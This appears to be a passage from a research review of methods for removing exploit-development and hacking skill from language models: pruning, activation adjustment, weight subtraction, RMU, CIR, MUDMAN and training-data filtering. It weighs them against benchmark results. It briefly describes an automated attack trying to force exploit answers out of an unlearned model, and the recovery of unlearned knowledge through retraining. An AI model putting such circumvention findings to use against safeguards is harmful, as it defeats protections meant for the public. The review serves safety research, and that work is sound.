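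Let S be the set of neurons that the composite skill uses, and K the set of neurons that at least one ability worth keeping uses. Deleting neurons can remove the skill without other damage only if some neurons in S are outside K and the skill fails without them. Knowing how many jobs each neuron does is not enough to tell whether either condition holds. Under the components-only hypothesis, every neuron in S is also in K, even if each neuron does only one job, so the first condition fails.

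If exploit development has its own part of the network, neurons that each represent one concept would make that part easier to find and safer to delete. But that part might share its neurons with other skills. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a single fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, most of which represented concepts related to the fact. A model might likewise store an exploitation technique across neurons for memory, data types and compilers, which ordinary programming also needs.

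Anyone trying to cut a skill out of a larger model also has more neurons to trace. In Tigges and colleagues' model, silencing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations raised the prediction error by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. Larger models needed more neurons for each token, though a smaller share of their total. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest.

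### Deleting the neurons for code

Experiments that remove skills have mostly targeted programming, which is easy to test and has plenty of data. Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, introduced selective pruning, which deletes the neurons that matter much more for the forget set than for the retain set. They usually measured a neuron's importance by its average activation, ignoring the sign, and scored each neuron n by the ratio

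Score(n) = importance on the forget set / (importance on the retain set + ε)

where ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. A neuron with an average activation of 0.9 on code and 0.1 on other text scores about 9, and one that averages 0.9 on both scores about 1. The procedure deletes the highest-scoring 2% of feed-forward neurons and then recalculates every score, because other parts of a network sometimes take over the work of a deleted part. Pochinkov and Schoots repeated this 50 times, until no neurons were left, and tested the model at each step.

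The experiments used several families of models with up to about 7 billion weights. The forget set was program code from GitHub, and the retain set was the Pile, a large collection of general text, without its GitHub portion. Accuracy was the share of next tokens the model predicted correctly. In the largest OPT model, reducing accuracy on code by about 80% also reduced accuracy on general text by about 20%. If the loss on general text was limited to 5%, accuracy on code could be reduced by about 35%.

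Neither of these trades would satisfy a developer who wants to remove a composite skill. A 20% loss across general text is severe, and a model that has lost 35% of its accuracy on code may still write working programs. The test is also limited because predicting the next token of a program is not the same as solving a programming problem. Pochinkov and Schoots ask whether pruning removed knowledge of coding principles or only the ability to handle code-formatted text.

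In a comparison closer to the problem of composite skills, Pochinkov and Schoots tried to remove Python while keeping other programming languages, which require most of the same knowledge. Python was harder to separate from other code than code was from general text. How a model was trained also mattered. Feed-forward pruning was less selective in the Pythia models, which were trained without dropout, a technique that switches off random neurons during training. Pochinkov and Schoots had expected the opposite, because dropout should encourage a network to keep spare copies of its abilities.

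### Adjusting neurons and blocking queries

*Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention* (Li, Sun and Weng, 2025) tested selective pruning on newer models, with school maths in place of general text. Pruning could remove maths and keep code, but when the researchers tried the reverse, the models produced nonsense after losing just 0.01% of their neurons. The paper attributes this to neurons that coding and maths share. In a small Gemma model, for example, the researchers found neurons that responded strongly to both programming keywords and numbers.

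Their own two methods need no training and delete nothing. The researchers used the training portions of MBPP (short Python problems) and GSM8K (school maths problems) as the forget and retain sets, targeting each in turn. They measured the results on the test portions, on MBPP+, which checks the Python answers against 35 times as many test cases, and on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. They tested models from Gemma-2b to Llama-3-70b and report the best of three runs.

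Neuron Adjust changes activations while the model is working. It first records the mean and spread of each neuron's values on the forget and retain sets, before applying the activation function. It then picks out the neurons whose means differ most, up to 3% of the total. Whenever one of these neurons takes a value v that is more typical of the forget set, the method may replace it with

v′ = m − s · (v − M) / S

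where M and S are the mean and standard deviation on the forget set, and m and s those on the retain set. Suppose a neuron averages 4 on code with a standard deviation of 1, and averages 1 on maths with a standard deviation of 0.5. A value of 5 is one standard deviation above the code average, so the method turns it into 0.5, one standard deviation below the maths average. The more typical of code a value is, the more likely the method is to replace it.

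Adjusting more neurons made the model forget more of the target skill with little effect on MMLU, though coding got slightly worse when maths was the target. The method worked less well on closely related skills. When Li and colleagues used it to remove one human language at a time, removing English, Spanish or Hindi worked well, but removing German, Chinese, Vietnamese or Arabic also seriously damaged the model's ability in at least one other language.

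Li and colleagues' other method, Key Space Detection, treats a layer's activations as a single point in a space with one dimension per neuron. They found that maths and coding problems fall in different regions of this space. The method draws a box around the forget set's points, extending α standard deviations from the mean in every dimension. In the last layer of Llama-3-8b, a box with α between 15 and 20 contained all the maths problems and no coding problems. If a query lands inside the box, the system stops and returns "Your query is not valid."

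Li and colleagues report that, for most targets, this lowered performance on the target by more than 80% and on everything else by less than 10%. With boxes for both maths and code on Llama-3-70b, the GSM8K score fell from 47.5% to 8.1% and the MBPP+ score from 51.1% to 0.5%, while the MMLU score fell only from 64.9% to 64.8%.

These are the best scores of any method here, but they measure how well the system recognises maths and coding problems. The weights are unchanged, so the model has lost no skill. A score of 0.5% means that nearly every coding problem in the test fell inside the box. MBPP+ checks the answers to the same kind of problem more thoroughly, so it can't show whether a differently worded request would fall inside too. Li and colleagues point out that the method is guaranteed not to harm the answer to any query outside the box. That guarantee also covers coding requests outside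 the box, so the model will answer them as well as before.

Blocking could still be useful to a company that runs the model on its own servers, as refusals are. Blocking exploit development would require a box that contains requests for exploits but excludes requests to debug the same code, and these are unlikely to be as far apart as school maths and Python. Li and colleagues acknowledge that removing a skill while keeping one that depends heavily on it needs a finer analysis than theirs.

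### Subtracting a skill from the weights

Xie, Teng and colleagues (2025), in *Reveal and Release*, changed the weights permanently. They first had the model write its own forget set. They searched for instructions that made it produce varied text relevant to the target, which they expected to match the model's knowledge more closely than an outside collection would. For coding, they gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct the problems from MBPP and collected 1,009 different answers, compared with 374 reference solutions in the original dataset.

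They then train a module, a small set of extra weights, on this material while the original weights stay fixed. Adding the module would make the model more inclined to write such code, so they subtract it, multiplied by a chosen factor. Next they train another module on material the model should retain, which was the training portion of GSM8K, and add that one. Finally, they train and subtract a fresh coding module. If W is the original set of weights, C₀ and C₁ the coding modules and M₁ the maths module, the final weights are

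W − 4C₀ + M₁ − 0.4C₁

The researchers chose the factors by trial and error, within rules about how much ability each step should remove or restore. The table gives the percentage of problems the model solved after each step.

| | MBPP | MBPP+ | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 65.9 | 55.3 | 74.4 |
| After subtracting the coding module | 5.3 | 4.5 | 59.6 |
| After adding the maths module | 10.6 | 8.5 | 68.2 |
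| After subtracting the fresh coding module | 0.3 | 0.0 | 65.1 |

By the end, the model could not solve any MBPP+ problems. Its maths score had also fallen by about an eighth, even though the procedure included practice on GSM8K problems. Because the retain set and the test used the same kind of problem, the maths score reflects retraining as well as retention. This is clearer in a second model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, where the procedure also took MBPP+ to zero but maths rose from 37.6% to 44.1%. Forgetting Python can't have improved its maths, so the practice must have outweighed any damage from the subtraction. Abilities that got no practice may not have been protected in this way, and the coding experiment did not test any of them.

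Xie and colleagues compared their method with RMU, an unlearning method designed for hazardous knowledge. On the Llama model, their method removed all the measured coding skill but damaged maths. RMU left the maths score unchanged at 74.6%, but the model still solved 15.9% of MBPP+ problems, more than a quarter of its original score.

Subtracting the coding module lowered the model's maths score by 15 points, even though Xie and colleagues believed their coding and maths modules occupied separate parts of the weights. They measured how far the main directions of the two modules' changes overlapped and got an average of 0.04 for coding. They describe the scale as running from 0 to 1, but with their settings the formula gives at most about 0.35, even for identical directions, so the overlap is larger than it looks. Two changes to the weights can also affect the same ability when their directions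 are nearly unrelated.

A removed skill can also partly return when the model practises related ones. In the third row of the table, practice on maths alone doubled the score on MBPP, from 5.3% to 10.6%. The effect was stronger when the researchers tried to stop the model from recognising people's names in a text without losing its ability to recognise organisations, concepts, locations and dates. The first subtraction cut its score on people from 0.54 to 0.25, where 1 would be perfect. Practice on the other four categories raised it to 0.48. Much of the ability to recognise people had evidently survived the subtraction, or was easy to rebuild from the related abilities. Further rounds brought the score down to 0.14, but the researchers did not test whether more practice on the other categories would raise it again.

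### Coding as a stand-in for a composite skill

All three studies removed coding, one of the abilities that exploit development requires. A model without it could not develop exploits, but it would also be useless to the programmers the developer wants to serve. Method B has the same outcome in the invented example of the three conditions, where the model loses the composite skill because it has lost one of its components.

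Coding is itself a composite skill, since it draws on reading, logic and arithmetic, so the experiments offer some encouragement. School maths needs the same three abilities, and Xie and colleagues' Llama model kept most of its maths while losing all its measured coding ability, so the shared abilities must have largely survived. But coding also has an enormous skill-specific part, made up of the vocabulary, grammar and standard functions of every programming language. Exploit development shares nearly all of that with ordinary programming. It may add only some techniques and practice in combining them, which leaves a much smaller target for removal.

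The test was also easier because the retained skill was maths. Maths and coding share abilities, but writing a Python function doesn't require solving school maths problems, so a model can lose coding and keep maths without keeping everything that coding is built from. Pochinkov and Schoots came closest to testing whether a model can keep those underlying abilities when they tried to remove Python while retaining other coding, and the separation was worse.

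None of the three studies checked for recomposition. None gave an altered model a Python manual, or extra time to work out a solution from the logic it still had, and then retested it on the problems it had failed. They also didn't measure how much retraining would restore the skill, which Pochinkov and Schoots left out because retraining large models is expensive. Programming would have been a good skill to test because its manuals are public and harmless, and any recovery would show as a rise from a score of zero on MBPP+.

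## What does unlearning hacking knowledge cost in general ability?

Researchers who try to make a model unlearn hacking usually target its knowledge rather than its skill. They train the model on text about cyberattacks so that it gets worse at multiple-choice questions on the subject, then test how well it still does in other subjects. Some of those subjects are closely related to hacking, which allows a comparison that the experiments with Python and school maths could not offer.

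### The WMDP benchmark

Most of these studies use the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of 3,668 questions from *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024). Experts in biology, cybersecurity and chemistry wrote the questions. Each question has four possible answers, so a model that only guesses scores about 25%.

The 1,987 cyber questions follow the stages of an attack. There are 271 on background knowledge, 20 on gathering information about a target, 1,242 on finding flaws and preparing attacks, 272 on carrying attacks out, and 182 on what attackers do once they are inside. In 881 of the 1,242, the model must interpret low-level code, a function, or a network packet. Many programmers and network engineers do this in their ordinary work, so the benchmark tests some component abilities as well as knowledge of attacks.

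A public list of dangerous questions would help attackers, so Li and colleagues ask about knowledge that leads up to the dangerous material, resembles it or forms part of it. They hope that a model that loses this knowledge will also lose the dangerous material. They checked this for biology with 122 questions too sensitive to publish, and scores on those questions moved with scores on the public ones. They report no such check for cybersecurity.

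They also argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, while a model with a high score may still be harmless if it can't combine what it knows into the right sequence of steps. So by their account, the benchmark measures the knowledge a composite skill requires rather than the skill itself.

### How RMU works

The same paper introduced RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), the method that Xie and colleagues compared with their own. RMU works on the list of numbers that one chosen layer passes on for each token, which are that layer's activations. Training pushes these activations far from their normal values when the model reads about hacking, and holds them in place when it reads anything else:

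1. Pick a random direction u, a list of numbers with length 1, and keep it fixed.
2. Run a passage from the forget set through the model and measure how far the layer's activations are from c · u, a point a long way out in that direction.
3. Run a passage from the retain set through the model and measure how far the activations are from those of the original model.
4. Adjust the weights in the chosen layer and the two before it to reduce both distances, and repeat with new passages.

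In symbols, the training minimises L = L_forget + α · L_retain, where

L_forget = average over forget tokens t of ‖M_new(t) − c · u‖²

L_retain = average over retain tokens t of ‖M_new(t) − M_old(t)‖²

M_old(t) and M_new(t) are the layer's activations before and after the change, and α sets how much the retain text counts. For Zephyr-7B, a small open model, Li and colleagues set c to 6.5 and α to 1,200. Suppose the layer has only two activations, which are (1, 2) for some token, and u is (0.8, 0.6). The target c · u is then (5.2, 3.9), and if the token comes from hacking text, the forget loss starts at 4.2² + 1.9², or about 21. If the token comes from ordinary text, moving its first activation by 0.1 adds 1,200 × 0.01 = 12 to the total loss. Training therefore allows very little change in the activations on text that resembles the retain set.

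An earlier version of the method steered activations towards those of a novice, but further tests showed that the direction has no meaning. The benefit came from making the activations larger, which leaves later layers unable to process them.

For the forget set, Li and colleagues searched GitHub for passages on offensive security and kept those that a language model rated at least 9 out of 10 for technical detail. They also collected a retain set on programming, operating systems and databases, but used Wikipedia articles instead because RMU worked better when the forget and retain sets were clearly different. Training on similar text tended to teach the forgotten material again. With Wikipedia as the retain set, the formula has no term that directly protects programming.

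### The damage to neighbouring subjects

Li and colleagues measured how much general ability the models kept using MMLU, whose 57 subjects include computer security and college computer science. The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after RMU.

| | WMDP cyber questions | MMLU, all subjects | Computer security | College computer science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 44 → 28 | 58 → 57 | 65 → 45 | 50 → 49 |
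| Yi-34B | 50 → 29 | 73 → 71 | 84 → 46 | 63 → 57 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 52 → 31 | 68 → 67 | 80 → 58 | 64 → 67 |

RMU lowered overall MMLU scores by one or two points. On Zephyr-7B, three older methods lowered them by 7 to 17 points while removing less of the cyber knowledge. But RMU's losses were much larger in computer security, where Yi-34B lost almost two-thirds of its score above the 25% expected from guessing. The losses in biology were also uneven, with virology near chance in two of the three models while college biology fell by at most five points.

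Li and colleagues wanted the models to keep their knowledge of introductory computer security, and they conclude that RMU "unlearns too much". They suggest that developers offer the unlearned model to the public and the original to vetted security professionals. Defenders would then still have access to the knowledge that unlearning removes, but a model with the full hacking skill would stay in use.

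The small change in college computer science scores is more encouraging for keeping the component skills of exploit development. A further test, which used RMU to remove physics knowledge, is also encouraging because physics scores fell sharply while mathematics scores, which reflect knowledge that physics depends on, changed little. But these are multiple-choice exams, and a model can answer questions about data structures without being able to debug a program that uses them.

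Many later papers, including *ICCU* (2026), report only a pooled MMLU score, which covers about 14,000 questions from all 57 subjects. If one subject of average size fell by 38 points, as computer security did in Yi-34B, the pooled score would fall by about 0.7 points. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) lowered Zephyr-7B's score on the cyber questions from 43% to 26% and its MMLU score by less than one point. A drop that small could occur with no damage to computer security or with the loss of nearly all the model's knowledge of the subject. Like Key Space Detection, the method leaves the weights unchanged.

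### A diagnosis instead of a single score

Lang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single-Value Metrics*, split both hacking knowledge and general ability into separate areas. Their benchmark, UNCD-Cyber, has about 34,000 questions on attacks, divided into 13 areas taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. Another 2,000 questions cover four areas of ordinary computer science. GPT-4o wrote the questions, and seven doctoral students checked them.

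The scoring comes from education research, where teachers want to know which topics a pupil has mastered as well as the pupil's overall mark. Each question carries labels for the areas it requires. A statistical model then estimates the chance of a right answer as

P(correct) = σ(f((θ − β) · q))

where θ lists a model's mastery of each area, β lists how much mastery the question demands, and q is 1 for each area the question requires and 0 for the others. The function f rises with mastery, and σ turns the result into a probability. After fitting this to thousands of answers, the researchers can read off a separate mastery score for each area.

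They tested eight unlearning methods, using reports on real cyberattacks as the forget set. Gradient ascent trains the model to get worse at predicting the forget text. NPO (negative preference optimisation) is a gentler version. Each can be combined with ordinary training on the retain set, or with a penalty for departing from the original model's predictions on that set. The task vector method resembles subtracting a coding module from a model's weights. The table gives the results for Llama-3-8B as percentages, except for fluency, where 1 is the lowest possible score.

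| | Attack questions | Computer science | MMLU | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 62 | 57 | 62 | 5.6 |
| Gradient ascent | 14 | 16 | 29 | 1.0 |
| Gradient ascent, retain training | 17 | 30 | 60 | 4.0 |
| Gradient ascent, retain penalty | 56 | 52 | 56 | 1.0 |
| NPO | 30 | 33 | 23 | 1.0 |
| NPO, retain training | 50 | 55 | 60 | 5.2 |
| NPO, retain penalty | 57 | 52 | 56 | 1.0 |
| RMU | 59 | 57 | 61 | 5.4 |
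| Task vector | 56 | 50 | 34 | 1.0 |

Five of the eight methods left a model that could barely hold a conversation. Gradient ascent with retain training lowered the computer science score from 57% almost to chance, though it looks successful if one compares only the attack questions with MMLU. NPO with retain training preserved computer science but lowered the score on attack questions by only 12 points. On the second model, Mistral-7B, however, the same method lowered the computer science score by 14 points and the MMLU score by 16.

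Across the models tested, accuracy on attack questions correlated at 0.97 with accuracy in computer science. This is partly because the wrecked models did badly at everything. Still, none of the eight methods removed most of the attack knowledge while keeping most of the computer science knowledge.

RMU did little harm to general ability here because it removed little hacking knowledge. It had brought other models close to chance on WMDP, so its effect seems to depend on the model, the forget text and the settings. *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* (2025) also finds RMU less effective on the cyber questions and suggests the cyber forget set is too small.

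The separate mastery scores showed that forgetting was uneven across areas. After gradient ascent with retain training, Llama-3-8B still did well in "collection", and NPO with retain training left "reconnaissance" largely intact. Lang and colleagues treat such remnants as a danger that an overall score would miss. For a composite skill, however, uneven forgetting could also be good, because losing one necessary area can make the whole attack fail. Judging this requires knowing which areas a given attack depends on, which the benchmark does not test.

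*Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) reports a better trade-off. Its method trains a model to do badly on offensive security questions and well on general computing questions. This greatly reduced offensive security performance with minimal effect on general computing performance. The result is encouraging, but practice on general computing questions may account for part of the score on them, as practice did for maths after Python was subtracted.

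### Why the nearest subjects suffer most

Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, trace the damage to how training computes weight updates. They computed the update that would make a small Llama model forget that Paris is the capital of France. This update disrupted the fact that Madrid is the capital of Spain 84% as strongly as it disrupted the Paris fact, but it disrupted the Paris fact only 16% as strongly when the sentence was in Russian. The update therefore targeted English sentences of a certain form more than the fact itself.

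This happens because the update to a layer is the product of the activations coming into the layer and the gradient, which gives the direction in which the layer's output should change. The update affects any other sentence in proportion to how much its activations overlap with the original ones. Suppose the activations are (2, 1, 0) for the sentence about France and (2, 0, 1) for the one about Spain. The first number represents what the sentences share, that a capital city comes next, and the other two represent the countries. The overlap of the sentence about France with itself is 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5, and its overlap with the sentence about Spain is 2 × 2 = 4. The update therefore changes the layer's output for the sentence about Spain by 80% as much as for the one about France.

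The overlap is probably also large for a passage about exploiting a flaw, because such a passage shares much of its vocabulary, syntax and reasoning with ordinary technical writing. It shares the most with computer security and rather less with college computer science, which fits the losses after RMU. Sondej and Yang measured the effect on simple facts, so its size for security text is still a guess.

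Damage of this kind also makes the forgetting easier to undo. Further training brings back much of what most unlearning methods suppress. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) trained models on other facts of the same kind after unlearning and recovered at least 88% of the original accuracy on knowledge from pretraining. Two methods from 2025 try to avoid the damage, and both were tested after such retraining.

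### Blocking harmful changes weight by weight

MUDMAN, from Sondej, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN*, checks every proposed change to every weight and discards those that would make the model worse on the retain set. Its training loop works as follows:

1. At regular intervals, make a copy of the main model, called the adversary.
2. Compute the gradient on a batch of retain text, add it to a running average r, and use r to train the main model.
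3. Train the adversary on a batch of forget text, so that it gets better at the unwanted skill.
4. Compute the unlearning gradient g on the adversary, and rescale it to length 1.
5. Set g to zero for every weight where its sign differs from that of r.
6. Apply what is left of g to the main model.

Step 5 is the main innovation. If g is (0.6, −0.3, 0.2) for three weights and r is (0.1, 0.4, 0.5), unlearning and retention would move the second weight in opposite directions, so the method leaves it unchanged and applies (0.6, 0, 0.2). About half of all weights have matching signs at any time. The researchers hypothesize that ordinary unlearning soon makes the unwanted circuits inactive, so training cannot find and erase them, and that the adversarial copy keeps them active. Removing the adversary did tend to weaken the results, which is consistent with this hypothesis.

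Sondej and colleagues removed Python from three models with 14 million to about 1 billion weights, and also removed hazardous biology. They report a 40% improvement over their own simplified version of TAR, an earlier method that also trains an adversary. They also tried deleting the neurons most active on the forget text, as selective pruning does, and found this much worse than deleting individual weights.

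Their tests for lost general ability were lenient, however. For Python, the retain set was Wikipedia text, so a model could have lost all its programming ability and stayed within the limit. For biology, they excluded every MMLU question about biology and health, the subjects where RMU had caused the damage, and allowed the score on the remaining questions to fall by at most one point. They did not test hacking knowledge.

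### Removing what the texts have in common

Sondej and Yang's later method, Collapse of Irrelevant Representations or CIR, starts from a weakness in that check. When they used one capital city to predict which weights would harm another, much of the damage got past the filter, because the harmful changes lay along whole rows and columns of the weight tables and shifted from fact to fact within them. Filtering by rows and columns cut the unwanted damage from 33% to 5% of the wanted forgetting. CIR goes further and removes shared patterns before it computes the update at all:

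1. Run the forget set through the model. At each feed-forward block, record the incoming activations and the gradients at its output, without changing any weights.
2. Find the average activation and the 24 main directions in which activations vary around it. Do the same for the gradients, with 36 directions.
3. Run the forget set again. From each activation and gradient, subtract the part that lies along the average and along those directions.
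4. Multiply what remains of the two to get the update, and apply it.
5. Optionally, train on a batch of retain text.
6. After each full pass, find the averages and directions again, because they drift as the model changes.

For activations, step 3 is

a′ = a − (a · m) m

a_pure = a′ − Σᵢ (a′ · pᵢ) pᵢ

where m is the average scaled to length 1 and the pᵢ are the main directions. In the example of the two capitals, this would delete the first number and leave (0, 1, 0) for France and (0, 0, 1) for Spain. Their overlap is then zero, and Madrid is safe.

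The researchers tested CIR on Llama-3.1-8B with facts from WMDP and stopped when the model's prediction error on Wikipedia text had risen by 0.1%. No earlier method lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point within that limit, so they raised the limit for those methods to 3%. After retraining, CIR had reduced accuracy 80 times as much as the best earlier method for biology and 30 times as much for cybersecurity. The NeurIPS abstract of *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations* gives 30 times and 6 times. These ratios are unstable because the earlier methods barely lowered accuracy. If the best of them lowered it by half a point, a drop of 15 points would be 30 times as large. In a version of CIR without retain training, which worked less well, accuracy on the cyber questions after retraining was 41%, still well above chance.

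Both versions show a smaller advantage for cybersecurity. Sondej and Yang suspect that some cyber questions are easy to guess. One asks what a setting called "max_len" does in a testing tool, and the answer is that it sets the maximum length of an input. A model that had lost this fact completely could still work it out from the name. Technical subjects may offer more chances for this sort of small-scale recomposition than virology does, because their names and designs usually follow a logic.

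CIR was allowed to raise the error on Wikipedia text by only 0.1%, which is a strict limit for general English but a weak test of programming. The retain set for the cyber experiment was text on computer science and technology, which should have helped. But the researchers did not report scores for computer security or coding, so it is unclear whether CIR avoids the loss that RMU caused.

A more fundamental limit is that CIR assumes common patterns are irrelevant to the target. That is reasonable for facts, since each is rare, but Sondej and Yang say it would fail for tendencies such as deceptiveness, whose patterns occur throughout ordinary text. A composite skill is somewhere in between. CIR would spare the component abilities, since they appear everywhere, and could remove special facts. But under the components-only hypothesis, subtracting the common patterns would leave hardly anything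 to unlearn. A technique that recurred throughout the forget set might also survive, because CIR identifies common patterns from that same set and would include the technique.

### From exam questions to a working skill

All these scores come from questions or prediction error, and testing a skill is very different. Deeb and Roger encountered this difference when they designed their retraining test. They split a set of facts in two, trained the unlearned model on one part and tested it on the other. If the facts are independent, any improvement must come from knowledge still in the weights, because learning the year of one event does not reveal the year of another. This inference fails for skills, because a model that practises reading code on some questions will read it better on the rest, whether or not it had kept the old ability.

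They therefore removed the skill-based questions from WMDP, along with those that relied on the same information. They state that their test does not cover unlearning capabilities such as coding. Sondej and Yang started from this reduced set and also dropped the questions with long answers, leaving 298 of the 1,987 cyber questions. Llama-3.1-8B did better than chance on 203 of them. The evidence for the most selective method therefore concerns short facts that a model can recall, which are a small part of what exploit development requires.

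RMU lowered the score on the full set, including the questions about interpreting code, but the models probably did not lose the ability to interpret code. RMU pushes a model's activations far from their normal values whenever the text looks like hacking, so one would expect the model to respond to such text with gibberish. Li and colleagues got gibberish when they used an automated attack to try to force an answer about a browser exploit out of the unlearned Yi-34B, even after 2,500 steps. The original model answered after fewer than 50.

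Practical exploit development, however, involves long stretches of source code, test programs, error messages and debugger output that look like ordinary programming. If such text does not trigger the disruption, the model may do most of the task as well as before. If it does, the model will also fail to help a maintainer reproduce a bug. A multiple-choice exam cannot show which of these happens, because nearly every question makes its subject clear in a sentence or two.

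No published study appears to have tested an unlearned model on practical security tasks. *UnlearningSoup* (September 2026) still judged the removal of hazardous knowledge by accuracy on WMDP and MMLU, and combined the biology and cybersecurity scores into one figure, their root mean square. A model that scored 25% in biology and 45% in cybersecurity would get about 36% on that measure, which would not show that it had kept much of its cyber knowledge.

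The choice of models may partly explain why practical exploit development wasn't tested after unlearning. Zephyr-7B and Llama-3-8B would probably have failed at it before any unlearning, so a later failure would not have shown that unlearning had an effect. An informative experiment needs a model that can already complete several tiers of a benchmark like ExploitBench. It would have to compare the model's results on that benchmark before and after unlearning, along with its performance on debugging, code review and repairing the flaws it was asked to exploit.

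## Does leaving a skill's examples out of training keep the skill out?

Unlearning starts from a model that already has the unwanted knowledge or skill, and much of it usually survives in the weights. Data filtering avoids this by leaving the relevant material out of training. But the material on a composite skill's component abilities stays in, and a model might learn much of the skill from documents that never mention it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as open questions whether filtering can limit a capability closely tied to a useful one, as offensive hacking is to defensive security, and whether models can learn dangerous capabilities from harmless text that a filter lets through.

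In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) measured how much of a skill comes from its own examples and how much from everything else. They left examples of particular skills out of the training data for models of chess, the board game Othello, molecules written as text, nested brackets and ordinary web text. Chess gives the clearest results, because a program can determine exactly which positions call for the skill and which moves are right.

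### Withholding the replies to check

The chess models are language models trained on games instead of prose. Each move is one token, and the model predicts the next move from the moves so far. The withheld skill was replying to check. A player is in check when their king is under attack, and the only legal moves are those that end the attack by moving the king, capturing the attacker or placing another piece in between. The player to move is in check on about 7% of boards.

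Replying to check in chess is a small composite skill. A player has to know where the pieces stand, how they move and which squares the opponent attacks, and needs the same knowledge in every other position. Replying to check adds little more than the rule that the player must deal with the attack on the king first.

Marosi and Antal used target thinning to withhold the skill. The target at each point in a training text is the next token, which the model learns to predict. Target thinning removes some of a skill's targets but leaves the text unchanged. The share of targets kept is f. At f = 0.1, every reply to check stays in the model's input, but the model trains on predicting only one in ten.

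They scored the skill with a measure called competence:

q = legal / (legal + unsafe)

Here "legal" is the probability that the model gives to legal replies, and "unsafe" is the probability it gives to moves that leave its king under attack. Background loss measures general progress. It is the model's error, in nats, in predicting unseen games at positions outside the thinned targets, and lower is better. Comparing models with equal background loss separates the effect of the missing targets from any difference in overall ability.

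In models with 9.7 million weights, keeping only 10% of the skill's targets delayed the skill, with competence reaching 0.70 only after background loss had fallen a further 0.40 nats. Removing an equal number of random targets caused no delay. The delay was similar in models of up to 3 billion weights, between 0.29 and 0.49 nats, so results from small models could be used to predict those for larger ones. When both methods left the same share of examples, discarding whole games that contained a check, much as a developer would discard documents, caused 78–87% as much delay as removing individual targets.

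### Good replies without the rule

Target thinning leaves the replies in the text, and a model might still learn something from them. Marosi and Antal therefore also trained models only on games in which nobody ever gives check, about 9% of the collection. They then showed these models the first check of unseen games. The table compares these models with fully trained ones, and the ranges cover four model sizes from 9.7 to 163 million weights.

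| | Trained on games without a check | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked the reply actually played first among the legal replies | 65–68% | 68–71% |
| Preferred the legal move on both of two paired boards | 65–78% | 93–97% |
| Probability given to legal moves | 45–52% | 85–91% |

The models' training data had no examples of check, yet they picked the human player's reply almost as often as fully trained models did. Choosing at random among the legal replies would succeed 29% of the time, and always choosing the most common move would succeed about 40% of the time. The paired boards show that the models were responding to the position. Each pair offers the same two moves, but the first is legal only on one board and the second only on the other. A model that ignored the board would choose the same move both times, so it would never be right on both boards.

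But the ranking leaves out illegal moves, which the rule exists to prevent. The models trained without checks gave about half their probability to illegal moves. A model with 64 million weights, which had read replies to check but was not trained on them, gave 48% of its probability to moves that would have been legal without the check, compared with 2% for the fully trained model.

The models had learned to judge moves, a component ability, but had mostly not learned the rule. Increasing model size from 9.7 to 163 million weights raised the probability on legal moves only from 45% to 52%. Marosi and Antal conclude that filtering delays a capability. That describes well what happens when a filter leaves some examples in, but with no examples at all, the models had still not learned the full skill by the end of training.

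### How large the deficit is

Marosi and Antal derive the effect of target thinning from the odds of a legal reply. Odds are the ratio of success to failure, so a competence of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1. Let O(f) be the odds for a model that kept a share f of the skill's targets, with all models compared at the same background loss. O(1) is then the odds for a model that kept all the targets, and O(0) the odds for one that kept none.

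The derivation assumes that a model's prediction is a weighted average of the training targets from positions that look alike to it. Some of these targets are replies to check, with weight f, and the others come from the rest of the games. Replies to check are always legal, so including more of them adds only to the legal side of the odds. The odds therefore rise in a straight line as f goes from 0 to 1:

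O(f) = f · O(1) + (1 − f) · O(0)

Now let τ be the corpus support, which is what the rest of the training data contributes, in units of what the skill's own targets add. The odds are proportional to τ without those targets and to 1 + τ with all of them, so O(0) / O(1) = τ / (1 + τ). Dividing the first equation by O(1) gives

O(f) / O(1) = f + (1 − f) · τ / (1 + τ) = (f + τ) / (1 + τ)

The natural logarithm of this ratio is the shift in log odds:

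shift = ln((f + τ) / (1 + τ))

Corpus support fell from about 0.15 at a background loss of 2.8 nats to about 0.015 at 1.85 nats. A model that keeps 10% of the targets has 22% of the fully trained model's odds at 2.8 nats (a log-odds shift of ln(0.25 / 1.15) = −1.53) and 11% at 1.85 nats (a shift of ln(0.115 / 1.015) = −2.18).

The deficit widens even though the model with fewer targets keeps improving. Suppose the fully trained model's odds rise from 9 to 1 to 90 to 1 (invented figures). The formula then gives these chances of a legal reply:

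| Targets kept | Earlier, τ = 0.15 | Later, τ = 0.015 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 90% | 99% |
| 10% | 66% | 91% |
| None | 54% | 57% |

The model with 10% of the targets made about three times as many errors as the fully trained one at the earlier point and about eight times as many at the later one. Corpus support falls because general progress helps a model most when it also has examples of the skill. The fully trained model's overall odds grew fivefold between the two points, while the model with no targets hardly improved, with its odds growing 1.5-fold.

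The formula fits chess closely. In the smaller models, keeping 10% of the targets lowered the log odds by an average of 1.07 over all positions, and the formula gave 1.03. Averaging makes these shifts smaller than at a single position. The formula also did well for a 7-billion-weight model naming countries' capitals. For six other skills in the smaller models, it missed by 0.26 to 1.7 unless the researchers fitted extra parameters. Even so, the general pattern held across all five kinds of text.

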